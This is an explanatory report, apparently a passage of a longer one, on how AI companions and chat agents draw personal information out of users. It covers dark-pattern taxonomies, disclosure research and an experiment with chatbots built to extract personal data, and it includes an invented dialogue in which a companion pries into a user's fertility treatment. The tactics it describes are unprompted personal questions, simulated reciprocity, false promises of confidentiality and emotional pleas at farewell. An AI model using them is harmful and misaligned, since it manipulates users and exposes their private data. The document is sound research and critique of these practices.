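# How AI Companions and Chat Agents Get People to Disclose Personal Information

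## Dark patterns, AI companions and why people confide in machines

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant, usually with a persona and a memory of past conversations. Suppose a user writes that work has been exhausting. The companion says it is sorry to hear that and asks whether she has been sleeping any better than last week. She answers that she hasn't, because her new antidepressant keeps her awake. Without asking for her medical history, the company that runs the app has obtained a fact about her health that she might have refused to enter on a form.

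She may have wanted to talk about the drug and been glad of the opening. A warm question at a low moment may also have drawn out more than she would otherwise have shared. Elicitation is chatbot behaviour that leads users to disclose more than they otherwise would. It is hard to tell apart from ordinary kindness in any single exchange, and much of the argument about how chatbots obtain personal information is about that difficulty. The argument also covers chat agents, which are chatbots that perform tasks such as shopping, advice or customer service and may act for the user.

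### Dark patterns on the web

The nearest established idea is the "dark pattern", which comes from the study of websites. The term goes back to *Dark Patterns* (2010), a blog post in which the user-experience designer Harry Brignull asked colleagues for examples to use in a talk. He applied it to designs made carefully, with a good understanding of psychology, that get users to do things they otherwise would not have done. He contrasted these with most bad design, which he said comes from laziness or mistakes. One of his examples was the low-cost airline that adds insurance to the basket unasked. Others involved personal data, such as social networks that make it hard to move content out of public view, and services that ask for a user's email password to find friends and then send messages in the user's name. He left out outright scams because he was interested in what above-board companies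 do.

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines dark patterns more narrowly, as interface choices that benefit a service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make "if fully informed and capable of selecting alternatives". The researchers' software visited about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of them, or about 11% of the sites. That is a lower bound, because the software read only text, and only on a sample of product pages.

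A pre-ticked box is a simple example of a dark pattern involving data. The German company Planet49 ran online promotional games, and its entry page included a pre-ticked box consenting to cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer and can read later. The cookies gathered information for advertising the products of Planet49's partners. Visitors who wanted to refuse had to notice the box and untick it. This design exploits what Mathur and colleagues call the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already in place. In *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union announced its ruling that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. Pressing the button to enter the game was not enough either, because consent has to be specific.

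Researchers agree more readily on examples like this one than on a definition. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compares 19 definitions from academic papers, bills and regulators' reports, and finds large differences among them. Nine mention no feature of the interface, and eight don't mention the designer. Some require deception, although nagging, a commonly listed pattern, doesn't involve any. The paper therefore treats dark patterns as a family of related designs that either change the choices open to a user or distort the information about those choices.

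The designer's intent is the hardest of these points to apply to chatbots, because a language model could learn to ask personal questions in training without anyone at the company having decided that it should. A workable definition for conversation therefore leaves out intent and treats a dark pattern as a design that leads users to act in the provider's interest in ways they would not choose if informed and unpressured. Intent may still matter a great deal in court.

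### What changes when the interface talks

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as a robot or virtual agent with enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to establish and maintain long-term relationships with users. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known products, and there are many smaller ones, such as Kindroid and Nomi. Companions and chat agents are not clearly separate categories, since people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT.

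The first difference between an AI companion and a ticked box on a screen, which is much the same for every visitor, is that the companion has a persona. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), users easily bring many human social expectations to the interaction once a language model appears as a speaker or companion. The paper distinguishes how human-like a system is designed to be from how human-like a user perceives it to be. Companies control the first directly but can only influence the second, and some users will see a friend where others see a text generator.

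Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that a relationship with an agent that remembers past interactions can matter emotionally and economically in ways that a one-off exchange cannot. They see the risk of exploitation most clearly in companions, where long-term interaction is meant to build a bond. Memory also lets a companion follow up on earlier disclosures. In the opening example, the companion could ask whether the user's sleep had improved only because the user had mentioned it the week before.

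The largest difference may be that conversation is open-ended. A person filling in a form can see all the fields and decide which to leave blank, but a conversation has no set end, and every answer supplies material for another question. This open-endedness also makes the practice harder to study from outside. The software that Mathur and colleagues used worked by grouping similar text from thousands of pages, whereas two users of the same companion may never see the same sentence.

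### Why people confide

The usual starting point is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973 to explain how people become close. They compared a person to an onion, with information anyone may know in the outer layers and fears, hopes and secrets in the inner ones. A relationship deepens as each person reveals more of the inner layers to the other. *Social penetration theory* (Punyanunt-Carter, 2022) describes this process in terms of breadth, the range of topics people are willing to discuss, and depth, how far they will go into any one of them. At each step, people weigh the likely benefits of disclosure against the likely drawbacks.

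Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, divide the depth of disclosure into levels and illustrate them with chat messages from an invented user, a product designer. The designer first shares public facts about some sketches for a device, then mentions loving to hold prototypes. Next, the designer admits to wanting a director's job without knowing whether the attraction is the spotlight or the control. At the deepest level, the designer describes feeling like a fraud because their chest gets so tight before they send work. The final message reveals health information, even though the topic has hardly changed.

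Disclosure both results from closeness and causes it. Kwok and colleagues cite 1990s research in which disclosure and liking reinforced each other, and in which people grew closer by answering increasingly personal questions. Later work found that small talk does not have the same effect. A designer can choose the order and depth of a chatbot's questions. Still, this theory of disclosure is only a loose guide. Its original version had relationships moving through stages in sequence, but Punyanunt-Carter notes that critics say people go back and forth, so a user who confides one day may return to small talk the next.

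Reciprocity is part of what moves people from one layer to the next. The communication textbook A First Look describes a "law of reciprocity", by which openness in one person leads to openness in the other. People tend to match the level of intimacy they have received. Between humans, the exchange is limited by the risk that whoever goes first takes. A chatbot takes no such risk when it mentions a bad day that never happened. This is an example of simulated reciprocity, in which a chatbot shows empathy or appears to share something about itself, inviting the user to share in return. Youngme Moon tested the reciprocity norm with computers around 2000, long before language models.

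People can reciprocate a chatbot's attention by sharing personal information, even if it reveals nothing about itself and asks no questions. *Tailored to you* (2026) takes the term "openers" from 1980s research on people whose attentiveness leads others to talk about themselves, and suggests that responsive, agreeable AI can work the same way. If so, counting the personal questions a chatbot asks will miss some of its influence.

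All this assumes that people apply social rules to software, a claim known as "computers are social actors". In its founding experiment, in 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues had students take a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on the same machine and others on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same machine gave kinder ratings, an average of 5.6 against 4.5, much as people are kinder when someone asks them face to face, "How did I do?" *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that similar effects appeared even in people who denied that a computer deserved social treatment.

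Nass's finding has not held up for desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, compared with 20 in the original comparison, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, in which case it would fade for chatbots too, but this is a conjecture. The experiment deliberately used a computer that never called itself "I" or showed any sign of a self or emotion, whereas companions are built to do both. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats CASA's core assumption as still valid, except possibly for desktop computers, and names a machine's use of language as a key trigger. For companions, the early experiments are best read as showing that a social response is possible. They are weak evidence about what happens over months, because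 they involved single sessions with machines that remembered nothing.

An older case shows that even a simple program can get people to talk about themselves. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, between 1964 and 1966. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains in full how it works. The program scans a sentence for keywords, splits the sentence using a template and combines the parts with a stock phrase. A rule of this kind can turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without any understanding of unhappiness. When a user in the sample conversation mentions her mother, the program prompts her to say more about her family.

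Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can respond to a mention of a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" and the patient will assume the remark has a purpose. From anyone else, it would sound ignorant. The user supplies the understanding the program lacks, and so keeps what Weizenbaum called a "sense of being heard and understood". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, students and colleagues who tried the program soon told it about problems in their lives, and some still felt intimacy with it after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. These are anecdotes, with no user count or comparison group, but they weaken the idea that people confide only because they mistake the machine for a person.

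The secretary's request also fits the explanation that people confide in machines because machines don't judge them. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps in early 2025, and several were more willing to seek support from the app than from people they knew. One said of her Replika that "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Hwang and colleagues add that users don't have to worry about annoying a companion, which is available at any hour. In terms of social penetration theory, the machine makes disclosure less risky, because there is no embarrassed silence and no friend who might repeat the story.

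However, what users tell an AI companion also goes to the company that runs it. Chiu and Foote distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns other people, from vertical privacy, which concerns institutions. On a social network, users can tell the two apart because the friend who reads a message is separate from the firm that stores it. With a companion, users confide in the chatbot and give data to the company through the same text box. *Self-Disclosure to AI* (2024) calls the result a paradox, because users' trust grows as the chatbot comes to seem reliable and non-judgemental, while its operator may store and analyse everything they say. The people Chiu and Foote interviewed were aware of this. Many held things back, and one described what he shared as "medium range" secrets. The study had 15 interviewees, some of them recruited from a Replika forum, so it can show that such caution exists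 but not how common it is.

### Disclosure and inference

Disclosure is personal information that a user states in a conversation, whether or not the chatbot asked for it. An inference is a personal fact that the system works out from what the user said. The woman in the opening example disclosed that she takes an antidepressant. If the system then records that she has depression, it has made an inference, which may be wrong because doctors also prescribe these drugs for anxiety and chronic pain.

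Elicitation and inference call for different defences, because a person can decline to answer a question but cannot easily prevent an inference she does not know about. A companion that never asked anything personal could still build a detailed picture of someone from months of talk about meals, money and sleep. Elicitation also makes inference easier, because longer and more personal conversations provide more to infer from.

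To show that a chatbot's design elicits personal information, researchers need to find a difference between what people tell a chatbot with that design and what similar people tell a baseline chatbot (the same model without the design). A transcript full of secrets is not enough evidence, because the user may have come to the app to share them.

### What providers and users gain

A provider has several reasons to want long, intimate conversations. If it sells subscriptions, a user who feels attached is less likely to cancel, and a companion that has stored a user's history is hard to replace with a rival that has not. If it sells advertising, longer sessions make room for more advertisements, and personal details help in choosing them. Conversations are also training data, and candid ones show how people talk about matters they seldom write about in public. But every reply uses computing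 power, so a subscriber on a flat fee who talks for hours may be unprofitable, and a reputation for prying could drive users away. These incentives are grounds for looking closely at a product, but they do not establish that any particular company has designed its chatbot to extract information.

Users gain from confiding too. Those whom Chiu and Foote interviewed went to companions for emotional support, advice and entertainment, and one valued being able to talk about problems without burdening friends. Hwang and colleagues describe the benefits and drawbacks of companions as contested, with studies on both sides. Chat agents also need personal facts to give many kinds of useful help. An agent that advises on painkillers ought to ask what other medicines the user takes. If it asked this during a search for running shoes, it would be an unprompted personal question, meaning one about private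 matters that the user's request did not call for. This test is harder to apply to companions, because a user who comes for company has made no definite request to judge the question against. A friend would ask a tired person how she has been sleeping, and many people use companions because they want someone to ask them such things.

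## How researchers classify conversational dark patterns

Most names researchers use for manipulative chatbot behaviour come from shopping sites, social networks and games. By 2022 there were so many names that people often could not tell when they were studying the same design. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) gathered ten taxonomies from academics, practitioners and regulators, containing 245 patterns. Revisions to two of the sources later raised the count to 262, and merging duplicates reduced it to 65.

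Researchers have arranged dark patterns on three levels. A high-level pattern is a general strategy, such as forced action, in which a system makes users do something extra before they can get what they want. A meso-level pattern is a particular approach within that strategy, and a low-level pattern is a specific way of carrying out that approach. Forced action includes a meso-level pattern called "forced communication or disclosure", which has four low-level patterns. One is "privacy zuckering", named after Facebook's founder, which means getting people to share more than they intended. The other three involve the user's contacts.

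The upper levels apply easily to chatbots because Gray and colleagues defined them without reference to any technology. The lowest level is harder to apply. They describe low-level patterns as visible or timed features that software can probably detect, like a countdown clock on a sales page, and a chatbot's wording is rarely so uniform.

*Tales from the Dark Side* (2016) covers only personal data. It reverses eight strategies that engineers recommend for protecting privacy. "Minimize" becomes "Maximize", which means collecting significantly more data than the task needs. "Obscure" means keeping people from learning what happens to their data, "Deny" means taking away their control over it, and "Fake" means claiming protection that does not exist. The paper also describes a Facebook page that showed pictures of friends who "will miss you" to users trying to deactivate their accounts. An AI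 companion that pleads with a departing user makes the same appeal, but on its own behalf.

The first study to extend the idea to how interfaces talk was conducted shortly before ChatGPT's release. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, found only two earlier papers on the manipulative use of social cues, both about robots. In August 2022 they asked 80 smartphone users what they disliked about how automated systems spoke to them, and 11 of these users then kept a diary of irritating notifications for a week. From the responses, the researchers identified four tactics: playing on emotions, being pushy, "mothering" the user and being passive-aggressive. Most of the material came from one-way app notifications, and the researchers wanted to understand the complaints, not measure how common they were.

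### The Center for Democracy and Technology's taxonomy

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, published a much longer list in May 2026. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) name 37 patterns that could apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as to companions such as Replika. They collected dark patterns from the literature on all kinds of technology, kept those relevant to chatbots, and worked out how each could appear in a chatbot. They then looked for initial examples in current products and sorted the patterns into themes. They started with hundreds of taxonomies according to their summary, but hundreds of patterns according to the version that the Social Science Research Council reposted. The second seems more likely.

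There are five groups. Nine patterns concern data and memory, eight concern misleading information, four keep users engaged, seven create a false social or emotional connection, and nine get users to spend money. (These numbers add up to 37 only if the four entries with double names, such as "Auto-play / Infinite Scroll", count twice.)

Four of the data patterns directly concern what a user tells the chatbot. In the example of privacy zuckering, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a feng shui room, and both asked for the room's dimensions, the furniture already in it and the budget. Joshi and colleagues concede that such questions can be helpful, and these probably were, since it is hard to choose furniture without knowing the size of the room. They worry about persistent questioning by a chatbot whose maker profits from long conversations.

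"Just Between You and Us" is a false suggestion that a conversation is private. When the researchers told Meta AI that they had a secret, it promised not to tell a soul. They contrasted this with a press report in which Meta's contractors described reading users' intimate chats. This pattern and "Safety Blackmail" both come from *Shaping Choices in the Digital World* (2019), a report by the French data protection authority, CNIL. "Safety Blackmail" means asking for extra information when someone is under pressure, as when a website requests a second email address just after a password reset. The chatbot example is weaker. ChatGPT answered some questions about lab results and then offered to interpret the user's own report, but it also advised leaving out the name and ID number.

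"Coercion" means requiring users to provide data in order to get access, or penalising them if they refuse. Joshi and colleagues cite the case of an academic who turned off ChatGPT's data consent option and lost two years of work because this deleted the whole chat history.

Another four patterns concern what the company does with a message once it has it:

- **Default Sharing** means storing everything unless the user acts. ChatGPT saves conversations unless the user deletes them or opens a temporary chat.
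- **Disguised Data Collection** means gathering data in the name of a better service and using it to build profiles. The example is Meta AI, which does not let users opt out of having their chats train its models.
- **Personal Information Public** means exposing private data without clear consent. Many people who pressed Meta AI's "share" button did not realise that strangers could then find the conversation.
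- **Difficult to Delete** means obstructing the removal of accounts or data. Google keeps some information about a person's use of its services until that person deletes the entire Google account.

None of these patterns makes anyone disclose more, but they affect how much harm a disclosure can do later. The ninth pattern, "Address Book Leeching", can expose the details of people who may never have used the chatbot. A company can collect these details from a user's contact list, or from messages to friends that a user asks the chatbot to draft.

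Several patterns in the other groups also involve data. "Bad Defaults" includes training on conversations unless the user objects. "Cuteness of Companions" covers attractive characters, which can encourage people to share personal and emotional information. Three more patterns use what the user has already confided. "Emotional Manipulation through Hyper-personalization" involves tailoring persuasion to the user, "Targeting Users when Vulnerable" involves timing it for when the user is vulnerable, and "Payment to Avoid Negative Consequences" could be a threat to erase a companion's memories unless the user upgrades. Joshi and colleagues report no evidence that companies target vulnerable moments, and they have not yet seen the payment pattern in a chatbot.

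A taxonomy drawn from the literature shows which dark patterns are possible but doesn't measure how often they occur. Joshi and colleagues took some of their examples from news reports and others from their own prompts, and they call them indicative rather than reproducible. In their summary, they nevertheless write that chatbots "frequently" use defaults and tactics that maximise data collection, which their method cannot establish. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) also adapted screen taxonomies but checked its categories against 482 reported incidents, although incident databases contain only what somebody thought worth reporting.

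In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) counted 276 dark patterns in five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). One researcher followed a fixed script through each app, from creating an account to cancelling a paid subscription, and two researchers then annotated each app. The main theme was money, for example a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Only a few of the examples they describe concern privacy or disclosure. Linky suggested that the user turn off a VPN, which hides a person's location. Replika's character keeps a "diary", and some entries seemed to the annotators to prompt more personal disclosure. The script included only a few chat messages, so the study cannot show how much these companions pry over weeks of conversation.

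### Six patterns, and a dialogue that contains them

Many of the 37 patterns concern spending, misinformation or storage. Six are enough for studying how a conversation draws out personal information. The example lines below are invented.

| Pattern | What the chatbot does | Example line | Nearest of the 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted personal question | Asks about a private matter that the user's request did not call for | To someone who wants a soup recipe: "Are you cooking for one these days?" | Privacy Zuckering |
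| Simulated reciprocity | Shows empathy or appears to share something about itself, inviting the user to share in return | "I had a rotten week too. What happened in yours?" | Playacting |
| False confidentiality | Promises privacy that the provider's policy or practice does not give | "Whatever you tell me stays here." | Just Between You and Us |
| Benefit-for-data exchange | Offers help or personalisation together with a request for personal information | "Tell me what you earn and I'll make you a budget that fits." | Disguised Data Collection, or Safety Blackmail if the user is under pressure |
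| Wrong guess inviting correction | Makes a false statement about the user, who supplies the true fact | "You're still in your twenties, aren't you?" | None |
| Retention at farewell | Answers a goodbye with an emotional or intriguing message | "Wait, I was just about to tell you something." | Agents Playing on Emotion |

The wrong guess has no counterpart, probably because Joshi and colleagues started from patterns that others had already documented, mostly on screens, and an empty form field contains no guess for the user to correct. The wrong guess may work well in conversation because a user who corrects a mistake might not think of the correction as disclosing information. Simulated reciprocity and retention at farewell draw on the user's sense of a relationship, and Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns."

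Researchers have scripted conversations that place specific dark patterns in chosen turns. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a project on detecting manipulation in chats, used a generator to write a trip-planning dialogue with flattery in turn 3, a bias towards one brand in turn 6 and a claim to human experience in turn 9. The generator's instructions required that claim to include a plainly stated memory or physical sensation, such as still remembering the smell of the bread. Two coders then checked a set of 150 turns, of which 51 were supposed to contain a dark pattern and 99 were neutral.

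The dialogue below is also invented. Ruth opens a companion app and asks for help writing a short message to her manager to request Friday off. Under the app's privacy policy, staff can read conversations and the company can use them for advertising.

| Turn | The companion's message | Pattern | What Ruth discloses in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Of course. What's your manager called, and how formal are you two?" | None, because the message needs both facts | Her manager is Colin, and they are on friendly terms |
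| 2 | "Here's a draft. What's happening on Friday? You seem a bit flat." | Unprompted personal question | She has a hospital appointment |
| 3 | "Waiting rooms are awful. I couldn't sleep the night before mine." | Simulated reciprocity | She is frightened, because the last visit went badly |
| 4 | "You can say it here. This is just you and me." | False confidentiality | It is a fertility clinic |
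| 5 | "Give me your medication and dates and I'll plan the month around them." | Benefit-for-data exchange | The name of the drug and the dates of her next cycle |
| 6 | "And at 35 you've got plenty of time." | Wrong guess inviting correction | She is 41 |
| 7 | "Does Colin know about any of this?" | Unprompted personal question | No, and she thinks he would pass her over for promotion |
| 8 | After she says goodnight: "Already? I keep thinking about you going on Friday." | Retention at farewell | She is going alone, since she and her partner separated in March |

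Ruth wanted a message of two or three sentences, which required a name, a tone and a day of the week. The company now also has records of her age, medical treatment, breakup and fear of losing a promotion. It could infer from the dates when she might be pregnant, although she never told it this.

The labels are easier to apply here than they would be to a real transcript. The calendar in turn 5 could be what Ruth needed, and a medication reminder requires the drug's name. Without a baseline chatbot for comparison, the annotation can only mark points where the companion's messages may have led her to disclose more.

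### Must anyone have intended it?

Definitions differ on whether a dark pattern must be intentional. *Tales from the Dark Side* reserves the term for designs that providers use on purpose and calls unintended ones "anti-patterns", a design term for solutions that backfire. The European Data Protection Board's 2023 definition, which CNIL quotes in *Will you be able to recognize dark patterns?*, covers interfaces that "attempt to influence" users into unwanted decisions about their data, and the word "attempt" suggests intent. The definitions from Gray and colleagues and from Rauh and colleagues do not include intent.

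There is a good case for keeping intent in the definition. Calling something a dark pattern accuses somebody, but no employee writes a chatbot's individual sentences, and a language model that generates billions of them will sometimes produce intrusive questions by accident. The list of 37 shows how broad the term becomes when only effects matter. It includes hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, even though Joshi and colleagues accept that these may be a technical fault. If every harmful output counts as a dark pattern, the term no longer distinguishes manipulation from technical faults.

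If a company rewards its model for replies that keep users talking, and replies that end in a personal question get more answers, the model will learn to ask more of them. The company chose the reward and can see the longer sessions in its own figures, even though nobody decided that the model should ask about a user's marriage. Joshi and colleagues add that dark patterns differ between platforms, which they take as a sign that design choices contribute to them. This evidence is suggestive, but platforms also differ in their users and models.

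A chatbot's behaviour counts as a dark pattern if it is a persistent tendency that serves the provider. This excludes an error such as a wrong date, which benefits nobody.

### Can a persona deceive the person who chose it?

In the companion apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, users could set a character's age, background story and even its "thoughts". A user who has written a backstory for a jealous boyfriend knows that he doesn't exist, and when he complains that she is leaving, she is getting what she asked for. It would be patronising to tell her that she has been deceived. Similarly, Alberts and colleagues don't count a mechanism as dark if people deliberately use it to stick to their own goals, though they might count it as dark if an app applied unpleasant pressure by default. Joshi and colleagues also accept that some users seek out role-play.

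These researchers reply that a technique can still work on people who know about it. People who know they are talking to software can still become attached to it and act on that attachment. This is true, but it does not by itself show that the technique is manipulative, because people also cry at films they chose to watch.

A user who agrees to a fiction agrees only to what happens inside it. Ruth can accept that her companion never sat in a waiting room. But the promise that "this is just you and me" concerns a real database and real employees, and she learned nothing about those by choosing a character. A theatregoer who knows that the priest on stage is an actor would still object if the theatre recorded her confession. CNIL similarly says that consent in general is not a blank cheque to the company that receives it. So a chosen persona can excuse simulated reciprocity, and sometimes a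 plea when the user says goodbye, but not false confidentiality. It is also a weaker excuse for behaviour the user never chose. Rauh and colleagues used only minimal or default customisation, and the characters still expressed vulnerability and longing from the start of the conversation.

### Does the definition condemn ordinary warmth?

Trained annotators who worked with Rauh and colleagues could not agree on whether a character's message of thanks after a purchase was a dark pattern or just good manners. Nurses and hairdressers also get people to talk by being kind, and people don't generally call that a dark pattern. If "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" counts as simulated reciprocity whenever a chatbot says it, cautious companies will build cold chatbots, and people with nobody else to talk to would lose the most.

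*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) counts a design as dark only if it lacks something that the standard version of the same function provides, and if this difference benefits the owner at the user's expense. Under this definition, warmth is acceptable in a companion because people expect it, but passing on confidences is not, because people expect a confidant to be discreet. However, companions are too new to have an agreed standard, and if companies set it, they could define prying as normal.

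Alberts and colleagues consider the purpose of an agent's warmth. They suggest that an affectionate phrase may be fine from a companion but more objectionable when it is used to push someone to agree to something they are reluctant to do. This approach focuses on the request, which is easier to examine than the warmth that comes with it.

### A working test

Three questions apply to any request for personal information: whether the task needs the information, whether the user knows where it will go, and whether the user loses anything by refusing. These questions are close to some of the strategies in *Tales from the Dark Side*, which calls collecting more than the task needs "Maximize" and hiding where the data goes "Obscure".

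The furniture questions mostly pass. The room's dimensions are relevant, and a user who withholds them loses only some precision in the advice. She may not know that the company stores her answers, but that is a problem with the whole service rather than with those questions. ChatGPT's offer to interpret a lab report does about as well. Meta AI's promise not to tell a soul fails the second question, and the academic's deleted history fails the third. In Ruth's conversation, turn 2 fails the first question because a request for a day off does not need a reason, and turn 4 fails the second. Turn 8 doesn't request a fact, but it makes leaving feel unkind, and emotional consequences should count too.

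Failing the first question alone is a weak sign of a dark pattern, because friends constantly ask about things that no task requires. Failing the second or third is more serious, because someone who misunderstands who is listening, or who is penalized for staying silent, is not choosing freely. A warm question that passes both of these is probably not a dark pattern.

The first question is of little use with companions, because users often don't give them a task. The test also applies to one request at a time, but Joshi and colleagues warn that patterns that are harmless alone can become a problem in combination. If a companion asked one reasonable question every evening for a year, the company would end up with a record that the user would never have agreed to provide all at once.

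## Experiments on getting people to disclose personal information

Researchers tested whether computers could get people to disclose personal information long before anyone could build a convincing AI companion. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) reports two experiments in which computers asked consumers for intimate information. The first found that people's likelihood of disclosing it was affected by reciprocity, with the computer first "disclosing" something about itself, and by the sequence of the exchange. The second provided evidence that an intimate exchange can affect how people behave as consumers afterwards. The paper, published in a consumer research journal, also discusses the implications for marketing.

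VentureBeat's *New book says we relate to our computers like humans* describes a similar experiment by Clifford Nass. The program remarked that most PCs had 2 MB of memory and that, as an older model, it had only 1 MB. Then it asked what the user felt inadequate about. People were much more likely to reveal something personal than when the program simply listed the machine's specifications. This is a journalist's account and gives no numbers, but it suggests that even a trivial disclosure from a computer can prompt people to disclose something themselves, though probably few of them believed the computer felt inadequate.

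Later studies with chatbots have mostly had similar results. According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), people disclose more to chatbots that disclose something first, but the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot's self-disclosure led people to disclose more deeply on sensitive topics and made the conversation feel more intimate.

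Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Knowing me knowing you*, a pilot study of online research, some participants received personal information about the experimenter before answering six open questions. They wrote significantly more about themselves than the other participants, but their answers were no more intimate. Pettinati, Arkin and Shim placed a robot near people during a scripted interview and varied how attentive it seemed. People felt that the attentive robot was listening, but they did not confide more deeply. How much people say, how intimate it is and how they feel about the listener can therefore change separately, which matters for interpreting the experiments with language models.

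### Chatbots built to extract information

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest of these experiments. It compared chatbots built to collect personal information with an ordinary chatbot.

The "benign" chatbot ran on default instructions. The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information in every exchange. The benefit-based chatbot answered the user's request and then asked for personal information, a benefit-for-data exchange. The reciprocal chatbot did the same but added empathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. It combined simulated reciprocity with something close to false confidentiality, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

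The researchers ran each strategy on three freely downloadable models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B. The number before the "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. This produced 12 chatbots, and each participant talked to one, assigned at random.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and gave them $4 for about 20 minutes. They told participants only that the study was about their experience of using the chatbot. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and were given some example openings. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire, learned the study's real purpose and could withdraw their data. Of the 600 people who finished, 502 remained after the researchers removed those who had failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot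 or ticked the same answer throughout the questionnaire. This left 40 to 45 people per chatbot.

To count disclosures, the researchers used a language model specialised in extracting information from text to search each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. One researcher then coded 60 conversations by hand. Agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An older tool scored only 0.32. The newer model's agreement is good enough for comparing groups, which was the researchers' purpose, but the absolute counts are less certain.

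People disclosed significantly more personal information to each of the three chatbots designed to elicit it than to the benign chatbot, to which most disclosed almost nothing.

| Chatbot | Personal information drawn | Share of 40 people confirmed to have given false details | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none in most conversations | 3 people | The point of comparison |
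| Direct | The most, level with benefit-based | 16 people | Riskier and less trustworthy than benign |
| Benefit-based | The most, level with direct | 17 people | Riskier and less trustworthy than benign |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | 4 people | No significant difference in trust from benign |

Zhan and colleagues expected the benefit-based chatbot to collect the most personal information, but it collected no more than the direct one. This may be partly because, in 54.1% of its conversations, the direct chatbot also met the user's request before asking for personal information, although nobody had instructed it to.

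To check for false details, the researchers sampled 70 people who said in the questionnaire that they had given the chatbot false information and 70 who said they had not. They compared any ages, countries or other demographic details in the conversations with Prolific's records. Only 61 of the 140 people had said something that could be checked, and 57 of those 61 had described their honesty correctly. The 40 people in the table are those whose false details the researchers confirmed. Many had already given Prolific the true answers, so they were hiding facts from the chatbot that the researchers could look up.

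The table counts people who lied but doesn't give a rate of lying. Users of the benign chatbot disclosed so little that they had few chances to lie. The direct chatbot collected more data points than the reciprocal one, but more of its users gave false ones. The researchers did not subtract false answers from the totals, so it is unknown which of these two chatbots collected more true facts.

Users' comments help explain the ratings. One user of the direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Users expressed discomfort in 33.6% of the conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit-based one. Some gave an obvious pseudonym, and others gave an age range or said they came from "a small city". A user who wanted advice on changing jobs was annoyed that the benefit-based chatbot asked for a name and age instead of asking about skills.

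Nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with the reciprocal chatbot, and people praised it for asking questions that followed from what they had said. A few found its stories about other people inauthentic or unnecessary, and one told the chatbot that it didn't need the information because it was "just an AI". Nobody complained in this way about its supportive manner. These comments suggest that the stories were the weakest part of the design and that patient attention to the user's own problem was the strongest.

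### What the summaries blur

Summaries of this study tend to conflate how much information people disclosed with how much they trusted the chatbot. King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), calls the reciprocal chatbots "the most effective". Euronews (2025) reported that people were more likely to share personal information with chatbots that first used empathy or emotional support. This is true in comparison with the benign chatbot, but the empathetic chatbot received less information than one that asked bluntly.

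The researchers call reciprocity the "clear winner" because the reciprocal chatbot collected more personal information than the benign one without raising suspicion, but the best strategy depends on what the collector wants. A fraudster who needs as many details as possible from one conversation might do better by asking bluntly and discarding nonsense answers, while a company that wants accurate profiles of returning customers would prefer the reciprocal chatbot.

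In about 85% of its conversations, the benign chatbot rarely asked for personal information, while the three eliciting chatbots all asked about equally often. The gap between the benign and reciprocal chatbots therefore combines the effects of asking and kindness. Comparing the reciprocal chatbot with the two that asked as often but without empathy better isolates the effect of kindness. In that comparison, kindness did not increase the number of disclosures, but it was associated with less suspicion and fewer confirmed lies. Most of the extra information probably came from asking for it.

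The differences between models fit this explanation. Mistral 7B collected the least personal information. It usually asked personal questions in the first two or three rounds, then only answered the user. Llama 3 70B collected the most, often by asking several questions at once. Its users were more likely to say that it asked for too much information, but they did not trust it significantly less.

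People mostly disclosed fairly ordinary information. They shared their age, hobbies and country most often, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They shared health conditions and income less often, either because they were more careful with these details or because the chatbots asked about them less.

### The form and the "12.5 times" figure

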